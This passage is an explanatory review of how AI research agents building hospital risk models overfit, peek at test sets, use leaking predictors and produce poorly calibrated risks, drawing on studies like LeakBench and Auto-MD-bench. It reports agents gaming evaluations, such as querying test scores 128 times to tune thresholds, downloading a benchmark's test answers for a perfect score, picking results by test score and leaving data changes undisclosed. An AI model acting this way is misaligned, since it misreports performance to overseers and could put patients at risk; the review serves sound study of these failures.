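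This is good evidence that agents overfit little when they see scores but not validation cases, their instructions don't push them to maximize the score by any means, and the validation set is large. The main experiments had at least 5,000 validation examples, and none used patient records. With 5,000 examples, 50 attempts and seven improvements, the ladder bound is 4.7 percentage points. For the hospital, a relevant average is sensitivity, which is measured on only 40 deaths. The same calculation gives a bound of 53 points, which is too large to offer any assurance. Actual errors would usually be much smaller than this worst case, but the theory doesn't guarantee this.

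Bertran and colleagues also cite a large reanalysis by Schneider and colleagues (2025) of how researchers tune model settings. Overfitting from tuning was common and usually mild, but sometimes the chosen settings did worse on new data than the defaults. A hospital with only 40 deaths in its validation data should probably expect tuning to pick worse settings than the defaults some of the time.

### Agents that use the test set

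When an agent picks the model that scores best on the validation set, that score tends to be too high. This does limited harm if an untouched test set can correct it. If the agent also tunes to the test set, the hospital has no unbiased estimate of the model's performance.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that trained legitimate classifiers to detect network intrusions. The agent then wrote a script that tried one alarm threshold after another on the benchmark's evaluation service, which returned test scores. It kept the thresholds with the highest test accuracy. The submission log contains 128 calls. One chosen threshold was 0.99992, an extreme value that the agent had not checked on separate data. The benchmark's judge still marked the run as valid.

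An agent could do the same with the risk threshold for a monitored bed. Hiding the 40 deaths in the test set does not prevent this if the agent can request unlimited test scores.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) uses an invented task to detect test peeking. A hidden rule sorts strings of coloured shapes into two classes, and the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A model that had learned the rule perfectly should score about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that the system had used the test labels.

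Researchers ran AI Scientist v2 and a similar system, Agent Laboratory, 20 times each. Neither system peeked at the test data, but one run of Agent Laboratory and five of AI Scientist v2 scored above the ceiling, three of them at 100%. In those runs, the systems had used only part of the data or generated new data, and some of the resulting papers didn't disclose this. A reviewer at the hospital can catch crude cases by checking that the reported test set has 2,000 admissions and 40 deaths.

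Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2 both used test results to decide what to report. Luo and colleagues took five finished experiments from each of 20 projects and ranked them from best to worst. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would choose as before. Agent Laboratory chose the experiment with the best validation score 78.5% of the time before the reversal and 43.5% after it. For AI Scientist v2, the rate fell from 82.0% to 31.5%. After the reversal, AI Scientist v2 picked the experiment with the worst validation score 49% of the time, which it had not done at all with the original scores.

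A reader of the final paper is unlikely to notice any of this. Luo and colleagues tested whether an LLM could detect four kinds of fault, including data leakage and choosing results after the fact. For each kind, it judged 200 projects, half of which had the fault. The researchers had planted some of the faults themselves. With only the paper, the LLM was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time. It did best on leakage, at 80%. For results chosen after the fact, it still missed a third of the real cases and wrongly flagged 27% of the projects without the fault. The LLM was a 2025 model, so a current one may do better, but it would also need the logs.

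### What the remedies cost when deaths are rare

With a sealed test set, someone other than the agent holds the test outcomes and scores the finished model once. Sealing the file may not be enough, because an agent with access to the hospital's database could look up which test patients died. AIRA2 did something similar on a public benchmark of financial questions. It downloaded the original dataset, built a lookup table of the test answers and scored a perfect 1.0, against a previous best of 0.78.

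Sealing the test set keeps 40 deaths out of training, and the resulting AUROC still has a margin of error of about 0.08 either way. Moving another 40 deaths from training to testing would reduce the margin to about 0.06 but leave only 80 deaths to train on. If the agent revises the model after a disappointing result, the test set becomes validation data, and the hospital needs about 2,000 more admissions for a new sealed set of the same size.

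**Separate data for search and final choice.** The hospital's remaining 8,000 admissions include 160 deaths. AIRA2's proportions would put 128 of those deaths in the training set, 16 in the search set and 16 in the set for the final choice. The SE for 16 deaths is about 0.067, so both the search and the choice would be noisier than with a single validation set of 40 deaths. AIRA2 gained so little from its separate final set that the added noise doesn't seem worthwhile for the hospital. Fixed splits, outside scoring and ladder feedback don't require setting aside any more deaths.

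In **nested cross-validation**, the hospital divides all its patients into five parts. The agent runs its whole search on four parts, using cross-validation within those four to choose a model, and the hospital scores that model on the fifth. They repeat this until each part has served as the test set. All 200 deaths then count towards the estimate, which reduces its standard error to about 0.019.

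This approach requires five complete agent runs, or 60 hours at 12 hours each. Each run must start without notes from the others, because those notes would contain information about its test patients. The result also describes the agent's procedure rather than one particular model, which is a drawback when the procedure is unstable, as it was in Sarwal and colleagues' repeated runs. If the hospital uses all 10,000 admissions this way, it has no sealed set left to test the model it finally installs.

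An outside program can count attempts by recording every model an agent submits for scoring, including the failures. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes an external evaluator that runs each submission and logs its score, timing and any failure, so agents can't improve their results by printing a false score. The count has to cover the whole project, because if a hospital runs eight agents that make 100 attempts each, the top score is the best of 800 attempts.

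Logging every model the agent tests does not reduce the number of deaths available for training, and it helps a statistician estimate how much repeated testing has inflated the best score. If the best of 100 closely related models has a validation AUROC of 0.86, a reasonable guess for its test AUROC is about 0.83. But neither the log nor a sealed test set will reveal that a model uses a predictor recorded after admission, because the test patients' records contain that predictor too.

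## Leakage of information that would not be known at prediction time

An agent working on the invented hospital's data might find that length of stay helps predict death. A model that uses it would score well even on a sealed test set but fail at admission, when nobody yet knows how long the patient will stay.

Researchers were making this kind of mistake long before AI agents were. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected reviews from 17 scientific fields and found leakage in every field and 329 papers with errors in total. One of the reviews, in clinical epidemiology, found errors in 48 of 71 papers. The true numbers are probably higher, since most reviewers read only the papers, not the code.

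Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight types under three headings:

| Heading | Types | Example in the invented hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data not properly separate | no test set; preprocessing on all the data; choosing predictors on all the data; duplicate records | filling in missing blood pressures with an average over all 10,000 admissions |
| Predictors that the model should not have | no subtypes | length of stay |
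| Test data that does not match the claim | test data older than training data; related records in both sets; a biased choice of test patients | one woman's admissions in both sets |

They give no subtypes for illegitimate predictors because judging whether a predictor is legitimate requires knowledge of the specific problem. One of their examples is a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it. A new patient has no such prescription yet, and the prediction is trivial for a patient who already has one.

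### Predictors recorded after the prediction time

Like length of stay, the final laboratory values and discharge codes in a hospital database may not be known at prediction time. A patient's last blood result may come from an hour before death. Discharge codes are diagnoses that coders enter for billing, typically after the patient has left. According to *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (2025), a practical guide, these codes don't show when doctors made the diagnosis.

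Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, measured how well these codes predict death during the same admission. They used 422,534 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a Boston hospital. Patients died in 2.0% of these admissions, the same rate as in the invented hospital. Three models trained only on the codes from the same admission had AUROCs between 0.971 and 0.976, higher than those of published models that also used the rest of the record.

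The strongest predictors included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. One model also relied on the code for superficial corneal injury. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that staff tend to record such minor problems when a patient is stable, so the code may indicate low risk.

They then reviewed 100 prediction studies based on MIMIC-IV or its predecessor, favouring those with the most citations per year. Of the 92 that predicted an outcome within the same admission, 37 (40%) used that admission's diagnosis codes, although the documentation of both databases warns against it. People built those models, but an LLM trained on this literature may well have learned to do the same.

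A model restricted to diagnoses flagged as present on admission can still use information that was unknown at admission, because under US rules coders assign the flag after they assign the code. If a scan finds an undiagnosed cancer on day four, the coder can correctly flag it as present on admission, though no doctor knew about it when the patient arrived. Ordinary time stamps can also cause leakage. A blood test stamped 8:00, when the nurse drew the blood, may not have a result until 11:00, so a model that runs at 9:00 can't use that result. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time at which the record system stored each value.

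### Predictors that reveal the doctor's suspicion

Some predictors are in the record on time but reflect only what doctors already suspect. An antibiotic order is a good predictor of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection. An alarm that a model raises after the order is accurate but too late to be of much use.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested this on a widely used model from Epic Systems, a US supplier of hospital record software. The model updates a patient's risk every 20 minutes, and antibiotics are among its predictors. The study covered 77,582 hospital stays, 4.9% of them with sepsis. The researchers scored the model three times, each time discarding more of its later predictions:

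| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. Before those orders, the sepsis prediction model was no better than chance. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that she suspected some of the data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis".

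Leakage explains only part of the Epic model's drop in AUROC at an earlier cut-off, because earlier predictions also have less data behind them. Kamran and colleagues built a comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not doctors' orders. When they moved the cut-off from the sepsis criteria to the first sign of treatment, the comparison model's AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 and the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The Epic model's AUROC fell by 0.06 more, which is a rough estimate of how much it had gained from doctors' suspicions.

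A better model can still predict sepsis before doctors begin to act on it. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's model at four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and from 0.80 to 0.90 before doctors' first orders. However, the outcome still depended partly on doctors suspecting sepsis, because the study's definition required a culture and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed or treated would count as not having it.

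### The same patient, and preprocessing before the split

The invented hospital splits its data by patient, but not every study does. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a study that aimed to predict gene mutations in new patients from tissue images but tested the model on other images from the patients it was trained on. Splitting hospital data at random by admission carries the same risk. The 422,534 admissions in Ramadan and colleagues' data came from 180,640 people, so such a split would put many of them in both the training and test sets.

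Zhou and colleagues report that in one AIDE run on Auto-MD-bench, the benchmark of 15 medical tasks, the agent built features from patient identifiers, which were in the training file but not the test file. It filled in the missing test values with averages, and the model's test AUROC was 0.442, worse than chance. The leak did not inflate the test score because the benchmark had removed the identifiers from the test file and split the data by patient. If a hospital had tested the model without either safeguard, the score might have been excellent.

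Preprocessing can also leak information between the training and test sets. Suppose the hospital's agent decides that 200 deaths are too few, and duplicates each of those records until there are ten copies of it. If it then splits the data at random into 60%, 20% and 20%, almost every copy in the test set will have another copy in the training set, so the model can appear to predict deaths that it has memorised. The chance that all nine other copies of a test record fall outside the training set is 0.4⁹, or about 1 in 4,000.

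Filling in missing values with an average over all 10,000 admissions also leaks information from the test set, but only slightly, because the 2,000 test patients barely change the average. Choosing predictors on the full dataset is worse. An agent that searches hundreds of blood tests for the 20 most strongly associated with death will pick some because they happen to fit the 40 deaths in the test set.

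A predictor can also contain the outcome itself. In a run on the diabetes readmission task, AI Scientist v2 included the outcome label in an aggregate feature that it used for training and validation. A hypothetical example is the readmission rate among patients with the same diagnosis, including the patient's own outcome. If the diagnosis is rare, that rate almost reveals whether the patient was readmitted.

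### How LeakBench tests agents

Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LeakBench*, published in October, tested whether agents choose leaking predictors when nothing stops them. All the tasks are to predict death in hospital, from one of three datasets:

| Dataset | Admissions | Died in hospital | Prediction time | Leaking features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic records | generated by a program | about 8% | admission | complications that arose in hospital, procedures, length of stay |
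| MIMIC-IV | 430,731 | 2.0% | 24 hours after admission | later laboratory values, procedures, length of stay |
| 12 Chinese hospitals | 1,793,961 | 0.52% | admission | diagnoses without a present-on-admission flag, procedures, length of stay |

Because the data is synthetic, its creators know exactly which columns leak. They set the strength of the leaks to match an earlier study of real admissions, in which leaking predictors raised AUPRC from 0.242 to 0.444.

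Every feature j has an availability label:

A_j = 1 if t_j ≤ t_pred, and 0 otherwise

where t_j is the time at which the feature becomes available and t_pred is the prediction time. If an agent builds a new feature from several columns, the new feature gets the lowest label among them. A frailty score made from age (1), previous diagnoses (1) and length of stay (0) therefore gets 0. A feature whose sources the agent doesn't declare also gets 0, so an agent can't pass the check by leaving them out.

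A program called the verifier compares the agent's chosen features with these labels. It treats using any feature labelled 0, or any overlap between training and test patients, as a fatal fault. It also checks calibration, net benefit, whether the agent reports results by hospital, and how the agent handles patients unlike those in the training data.

In the main experiment, agents inspected the synthetic data with Python and then submitted a modelling decision. They worked under four conditions:

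- **A:** the agent must maximise AUROC, and the instructions give no prediction time.
- **B:** the instructions add that the model must predict at admission and use nothing recorded later.
- **C:** they also warn that a verifier will check for leakage.
- **D:** the agent gets the verifier's findings and can revise its decision.

The table gives the number of runs in which the agent chose at least one leaking feature.

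| Condition | DeepSeek V3, August | GPT-4o, August | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, September | GPT-6-astra, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| B | 9/10 | 4/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| C | 5/10 | 0/10 | not run | not run |
| D | 0/10 | 0/10 | not run | not run |

DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o were already old in August 2026, and the researchers have no raw logs of their runs. The September runs have full logs and are better evidence about current agents. In the September runs, stating the prediction time stopped the leaks, and a hospital can easily do this. It may not always work, because a result of 0/10 is compatible with a true leak rate of up to 31%.

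The software around the models and the settings also changed between August and September, so the improvement doesn't prove that newer LLMs obey such instructions better. The September results for DeepSeek are from a second batch. In the first batch, which allowed fewer steps, nine of the 20 runs ended without a readable decision. Among the other 11, the agent leaked in all 3 runs under condition A and none of the 8 under condition B, a difference in the same direction as in the second batch.

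Claude Fable 5.1 was the exception, never choosing a leaking feature in three runs under each of conditions A and B. It confirmed that these features raised the AUROC but excluded them because they would not be available at admission. A capable LLM can evidently fill in the missing requirement. Three runs per condition can't show how reliably it does so, because a true leakage rate as high as 70% could produce three clean runs. An earlier Claude model leaked in all four of its runs without a stated prediction time, but the setup was different, so the comparison is weak evidence of progress.

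### Why a simple optimiser leaks too

Bao and colleagues ran the same task with a program that contains no language model. It uses greedy forward selection, a decades-old method:

1. Start with no features.
2. Try adding each remaining feature in turn, and measure the validation AUROC.
3. Keep the feature that raises the AUROC most.
4. Repeat until no feature helps.

In ten runs on synthetic data, this program selected every leaking feature every time, adding the first at step 2.8 on average. It selected length of stay because that feature improves the score, which requires no understanding of admissions and no intent to cheat.

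The instructions in condition A amount to the problem

maximise AUROC(S)

where S is the set of features. The hospital wants the solution to a different problem:

maximise AUROC(S), subject to A_j = 1 for every feature j in S.

Unless the task limits the model to information known at prediction time, the leaking model is a correct solution to the task as stated. Bao and colleagues therefore attribute the result to a badly specified objective. They call it "reward hacking" but don't suggest that the agents intended it.

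In condition B, the instructions do contain the constraint, but DeepSeek V3 broke it in nine out of ten runs. Bao and colleagues consider this closer to gaming the specification, but it is still not evidence of intent. Without logs, nobody can rule out that the model failed to identify which columns came later or lost track of the instruction while comparing scores.

Changing the score doesn't solve the problem either. When the researchers had the program maximise AUPRC, it again chose every leaking feature in all ten runs, and the first entered at step 2.6 on average. A leaking feature improves almost any measure of predictive performance, so something other than the score has to exclude it.

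### Why AUROC hides the leak

On MIMIC-IV, the leaking features raised AUROC by 0.07 and AUPRC by 0.38. The invented hospital's test set, with 40 deaths and 1,960 survivors, shows how leakage can raise AUPRC so much more than AUROC.

Suppose a model without leakage correctly predicts 20 of the 40 deaths, a sensitivity of 50%, and also flags 98 survivors. Its precision is 20/118, or 17%. A model with leakage predicts the same 20 deaths but flags only 20 survivors, so its precision is 20/40, or 50%. That difference matters a lot to a nurse who has to respond to the alarms, but the false positive rate, which AUROC uses, falls only from 5% to 1%.

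To work out the effect on the full scores, we can assume that survivors are spread evenly among the flagged patients and that the other 20 deaths keep their positions. The clean model then ranks 4.9 survivors for every death in the flagged part of the list, and the leaking model ranks one.

| | Clean model | Leaking model | Effect on the full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors flagged | 98 | 20 | AUROC rises by 0.01 |
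| Precision | 17% | 50% | AUPRC rises by 0.17 |

The AUROC gain comes from 819 more pairs in the right order, out of 78,400. The gain could not be large because the clean model already ranks each of the 20 deaths above at least 95% of the survivors. Even if the leaking model ranked all 20 at the very top, AUROC could rise by at most half of the remaining 5%, which is 0.025.

A strong leak raises AUROC noticeably. A rise of 0.07 is several times the gain from 12 hours of agents' work on Zhou and colleagues' intensive care tasks, and a statistician who saw both scores side by side would question the difference. But a leaderboard or a final report usually gives only the leaking model's score. On LeakBench's synthetic data, one agent reached an AUROC of 0.86 with leaking features, which looks like a good result to a reader who doesn't see that it fell to 0.78 after repair.

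AUPRC reacts more strongly to leakage than AUROC does, but a high AUPRC doesn't prove leakage. AUPRC depends on how common the outcome is, so a model without leakage can exceed any threshold. The two metrics can also move in opposite directions. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), when researchers counted only predictions made before the first lactate order, AUROC fell to 0.75 and AUPRC rose to 0.38 under one definition of sepsis.

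### Tracing, refitting and masking

The most direct way to find a leak is to trace each feature back to its source columns and check when each value became available. LeakBench's verifier does this using the agent's declarations. When the agent writes code, the verifier can also extract the sources from the code that built the features and check the declarations against them. Ramadan and colleagues advise fixing the prediction time in advance and having clinicians and database staff help with the tracing. They also want papers to state briefly when each type of variable becomes available.

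A reviewer can also remove the suspect features, refit the same type of model and compare the scores. On the Chinese hospital data, an agent using a small local LLM reported an AUPRC of 0.28, which fell to 0.14 without the leaking features. The drop measures how much those features raised the score, but a drop alone doesn't show that a feature leaks. Removing age from a model that predicts death in hospital would also lower its score, and age is a legitimate predictor. Removing one leaking feature may barely change the score if another carries the same information, which is probably true of length of stay and the number of procedures.

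Training a model on the suspect features alone can reveal more than training one without them. Ramadan and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.97 from billing codes alone, which is too high for a model really predicting early in the stay.

The third method is to delete everything recorded after the prediction time, rerun the finished model's code and see whether its earlier predictions change. They shouldn't, because a prediction for hour 10 can't depend on what happens in hour 15. Zhou and colleagues applied this test to the three hourly sepsis-alarm tasks in Auto-MD-bench:

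1. For a patient with n hourly records, draw a random fraction u between 0.40 and 0.90.
2. Keep the first u × n records, rounded down, but at least four if the patient has that many. Delete the rest.
3. Rerun the code that produced the submission.
4. Compare the alarms at the remaining hours with those from the full records.
5. Flag the run if more than 0.1% of the alarms changed, either over all remaining hours or over each patient's last remaining hour.

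Checking the last remaining hour separately is useful because a model that uses data from just one hour ahead would change its output only in that last hour.

The researchers tested 13 runs, nine by AIDE and four by AI Scientist v2. Three of the AIDE runs broke the rule by using data from later hours to set earlier predictions or alarms. Rerunning their code on the complete records changed no alarms, so randomness in the code was not the cause. The researchers did not test Codex or Autoresearch, the two agents with the best scores. The three faulty runs kept their scores and still counted as valid submissions because the benchmark's validity check covers only the file format.

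Masking tests what the code does, so unlike tracing, it doesn't rely on what the agent declares. The invented hospital could delete everything the database stored after admission and run the model on what remains. A model that uses length of stay would either crash or change its predictions. But the test requires runnable code and reliable storage times. It would miss a diagnosis that a coder entered after discharge if the database gave it the date of admission.

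### Name filters and repair

A simpler defence is a list of forbidden column names, such as "length of stay". Bao and colleagues tested one by renaming the seven columns in the synthetic data and changing nothing else. One version replaced all the names with meaningless codes, and another gave the leaking columns innocent names, such as "severity_index" for length of stay. The filter caught the leak in all 10 runs with the original names, but in none of the runs with either set of new names. The verifier, which judges columns by their source, caught every leak. The forward-selection program chose the same three leaking columns whatever their names.

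Readable column names may help an LLM agent avoid leakage. With readable names, an agent running a small local LLM leaked in three of five runs. With meaningless or misleading names, it leaked in all five runs that gave a usable answer. The sample is tiny, but the result makes sense because an LLM can reason about when "length of stay" becomes available, but not "f_03". A hospital that gives an agent a table with cryptic column names should also give it a data dictionary.

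The researchers compared several ways of dealing with a leaking submission:

| Defence | Runs with a leak left | Works after renaming | Produces a usable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10/10 | no | no |
| Filter on column names | 0/10 | no | yes |
| Remove forbidden columns before the search | 0/10 | yes | yes |
| Reject any leaking submission | 0/10 | yes | no |
| Trace sources, drop leaking features and refit | 0/10 | yes | yes |

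None of these defences uses an LLM. Condition D, which also worked, has the LLM revise its own decision after receiving the verifier's findings. In three runs where the verifier identified the offending features, DeepSeek removed them all in one round. The repaired models had an average AUPRC of 0.269, compared with 0.261 for a model the researchers designed by hand.

Whether the LLM removed the leaks depended on the content of the feedback. A small local LLM removed every leak in all three runs when the verifier stated only the principle that predictors must be available at admission. It kept the leaks in all three runs when it was told only that it had failed, or when it got another attempt without feedback. Naming the leaking features gave slightly better models than stating the principle (an AUPRC of 0.261 against 0.226), because the LLM sometimes also removed legitimate features when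 given only the principle.

Still, Bao and colleagues conclude that the LLM's repair was unnecessary on this task, because dropping the flagged features and refitting removed the leak just as well. They suggest that an LLM might help with faults that can't be written as a fixed rule, such as a flaw in a plan written in plain English, but they didn't test this.

They prefer tracing to removing forbidden columns in advance because, they argue, tracing needs no list of what to forbid. The advantage seems small, because someone must first label every source column as available at prediction time or not, which is much the same work. For the invented hospital, removing the late columns before the agent starts looks safer, because the agent then can't use, disguise or misdescribe them.

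### What the check cannot see

The verifier made no mistakes on 90 test cases with known answers, including cases with disguised and combined features. The test covered only what the verifier can check, and Bao and colleagues list several faults outside that scope.

The verifier accepted a leaking feature in all 10 tests where the submission falsely declared only clean sources for it. An agent might make this error without intending to deceive, for example if it loses track of where a feature came from after several hours of edits. Extracting the sources from the code reduces the risk, and masking can catch some of the remaining cases.

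The labels apply to features, so the verifier does not detect preprocessing code that rescales a blood test using the average of all patients, including those in the test set. It also misses code that smooths heart rate by averaging the hours before and after each reading, unless the agent declares the result as a new feature. Withholding the test file from the agent prevents the first error from affecting the test score, but not the validation score, because the agent usually makes the validation split itself.

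If the database records the wrong time for death or the onset of sepsis, the model can learn from events that happened after the outcome, even if every availability label is correct.

The label also misses leaks of doctors' suspicions, because it marks only whether information is available when the model runs. An antibiotic order placed at 9:00 is available to a model that runs at 10:00, so it gets a 1 even though it reflects a doctor's suspicion. To find this kind of leak, a hospital has to repeat Kamran and colleagues' test, scoring only the predictions made before the first antibiotic order.

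LeakBench's labels may also be wrong. For the Chinese hospitals, it counts a diagnosis as available if it has a present-on-admission flag. Ramadan and colleagues' warning about US flags may apply here too. If so, some of the models that LeakBench treats as clean use diagnoses that doctors made days after admission. No independent clinicians have yet checked the labels for either real dataset. Bao and colleagues call this their main limitation and describe LeakBench as a testbed, not a validated benchmark. They have begun a study in which clinicians will judge the labels and 22 sample submissions without seeing the verifier's verdicts.

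The other limits they state concern the size and realism of the experiments. Each condition had at most ten runs, and the repair experiments had three. The comparison of conditions A to D used only synthetic data, in which deaths are about four times as common as in MIMIC-IV. Three of the seven columns in the synthetic data leak, and their original names make this fairly obvious. A real hospital database can have hundreds of columns, and labelling them all correctly may be much harder than checking an agent's choices against the labels.

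## Calibration of the predicted risks

A model with no leaking predictors can still give every patient the wrong risk. Suppose a hospital offers a monitored bed to anyone with at least a 10% predicted risk of death. If the model triples every risk, a patient with a true risk of 4% gets a prediction of 12%, and the hospital offers them a bed. Tripling the risks would not change the AUROC.

*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, on 2 million British patients. The AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.771 and 0.776, but NICE Framingham overestimated the risks. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

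Patients also base their own decisions on predicted risks. A couple who hear an inflated estimate of their chance of a baby after IVF may go through treatment they would otherwise have refused. Calibration matters much less when a hospital has ten monitored beds and gives them to the ten patients with the highest scores, but it still matters for deciding whether ten beds is the right number.

### Measuring calibration

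Suppose a well-calibrated model gives the hospital's 2,000 test admissions one of four risks:

| Predicted risk | Admissions | Predicted deaths | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1,400 | 7 | 7 |
| 2% | 400 | 8 | 8 |
| 10% | 150 | 15 | 15 |
| 20% | 50 | 10 | 10 |

The AUROC of this model is 0.83.

Calibration-in-the-large compares the observed and predicted totals. The observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio is the number of deaths divided by the sum of the predicted risks, here 40/40 = 1. A ratio below 1 means that the model overestimates risk on average. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) evaluate a model for ovarian cancer with an AUROC of 0.91 and an O:E ratio of 1.23. Although the model ranked the women very well by risk, the number of cancers was 23% higher than it predicted.

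The calibration intercept expresses the same kind of error in log-odds, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). A statistician fits this equation to the test patients, with p̂ as the model's prediction and a as the only unknown:

logit(P(death)) = a + logit(p̂)

The ideal value of a is 0, and a negative value means overestimation. The calibration slope is b in a second equation:

logit(P(death)) = a′ + b × logit(p̂)

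The ideal calibration slope is 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, which is typical of an overfitted model. For example, if a model has a slope of 0.5 and its predictions of 2% are accurate, patients with a predicted risk of 10% have an actual risk of about 4.5%. Those with a predicted risk of 0.4% have an actual risk of about 0.9%.

A calibration curve plots the observed death rate against the predicted risk, so a perfectly calibrated model's curve lies on the diagonal. The curve can show that a model overestimates high risks and underestimates middling ones, which a single number may miss. A precise curve needs a lot of data, and the 2019 paper cites a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without. For smaller datasets, it describes reporting only the intercept and slope as defensible. The hospital's test set is below the minimum, with 40 deaths.

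ECE divides patients into groups, or bins, by predicted risk and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |p̄_b − ȳ_b|

Here n_b is the number of patients in bin b, N is the total, p̄_b is the average prediction in the bin and ȳ_b is the observed rate. The Brier score is the mean squared error of the predictions, with y equal to 1 for a death and 0 for a survivor:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (p̂ − y)²

Lower is better for both. The Brier score reflects discrimination as well as calibration, and on average only the true risks achieve the best score. The size of a Brier score is hard to interpret when deaths are rare. The model in the table scores 0.01815, and a model that gives everyone a 2% risk scores 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. The scaled Brier score measures the improvement as 1 − 0.01815/0.0196, or about 7%.

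### A useless model with a perfect ECE

If a model gives all 2,000 patients a risk of 2%, and 2% of them have the outcome, its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, because all the patients fall into one bin where the average prediction matches the observed rate. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on uncertainty estimates, makes this point about classifiers that ignore their inputs.

A model that predicts the average risk for everyone can even have a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than a well-calibrated model that predicts individual risks. With ten equal-sized groups and only 40 deaths expected, chance alone would give the well-calibrated model an ECE of about 0.006 on average. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that predicting the average for everyone does at least as well as predicting the true risks on other existing measures of calibration error.

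The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. With ten bins of equal width, the first bin contains everyone with a predicted risk below 10%, which is 1,800 of the hospital's 2,000 patients. Suppose a model predicted a risk of 1% for the 1,400 lowest-risk patients, whose actual risk is 0.5%, and 0.25% for the next 400, whose actual risk is 2%. The bin would have 15 predicted and 15 actual deaths, so the ECE would be zero, although those 400 patients die at eight times the predicted rate.

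ECE also depends on how common the outcome is. A model that doubled every risk in this hospital would have an ECE of only 0.02. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) adds that ECE tends to fall as the sample grows, even if the model's calibration stays the same. A low ECE is therefore weak evidence of good calibration, but a high one reveals a serious problem.

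### How well the agents' models were calibrated

On Auto-MD-bench, the benchmark of 15 medical tasks, Zhou and colleagues found many high values. The table gives the average ECE for each agent and for the simple baselines:

| Tasks | Simple baselines | AIDE | Codex | Autoresearch | AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 0.027 | 0.128 | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.072 |
| Survival | 0.027 | 0.045 | 0.076 | 0.061 | 0.048 |
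| Classification | 0.031 | 0.280 | 0.113 | 0.087 | 0.102 |
| Hourly sepsis alarms | 0.018 | 0.066 | 0.065 | 0.090 | 0.078 |

Codex and Autoresearch had better primary scores than the baselines but about three times the calibration error. Submissions with nearly equal primary scores can also differ widely in calibration. On the diabetes readmission task, a Codex submission had an AUROC of 0.670 and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.006, while an AI Scientist v2 submission had an AUROC of 0.671 and an ECE of 0.154. About 11% of these patients are readmitted within 30 days. If the AI Scientist v2 model's errors were all overestimates, its average predicted risk was about 26%.

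Ten of the 15 tasks were easy tests of calibration because their training and test patients came from the same population. According to the 2024 guidance from Van Calster's group, any properly developed model should have an O:E ratio close to 1 under those conditions. Good calibration is harder to achieve in patients from another hospital.

The averages also combine well-calibrated runs with very poorly calibrated ones. Codex's three runs on the readmission task had a mean ECE of 0.133 with a standard deviation of 0.221, which is consistent with two runs near 0.005 and one near 0.39. On one intensive care task, Codex (ECE 0.015) and Autoresearch (0.009) were better calibrated than the baseline (0.096).

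Two practices accounted for most of the excess error over the baselines. Runs that submitted ranks as if they were probabilities made up 14% of valid runs and contributed 75% of the excess. Another 9% of runs gave the rare outcome extra weight without correcting the probabilities afterwards, and they contributed 18%. The remaining 77% of runs contributed 7%. Zhou and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to identify these practices in the agents' code. A second pass by the same LLM over some of the runs agreed with the first on about 95% of the fields, but this tests consistency more than accuracy.

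Some of the errors in handling censored patients also distorted the predicted risks. In one Autoresearch run on a national health survey, a mistake in weighting these patients lowered the predicted chance of survival to between 10% and 30% in some years of the survey.

### Ranks submitted as probabilities

Agents often combine several models, whose outputs may be on different scales. Averaging each patient's ranks across the models rather than their raw outputs, as AIBuildAI did in its image contest, avoids this problem and is reasonable when only AUROC matters.

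A patient's rank, scaled from 0 to 1, does not estimate their risk. In a hypothetical hospital where 2% of patients die, the patient in the middle of the list would get 0.50, and the average over all patients would also be 0.50. On the readmission task, subtracting the true rate of 0.11 from the average rank of 0.50 gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.39, which matches the value inferred for Codex's worst run.

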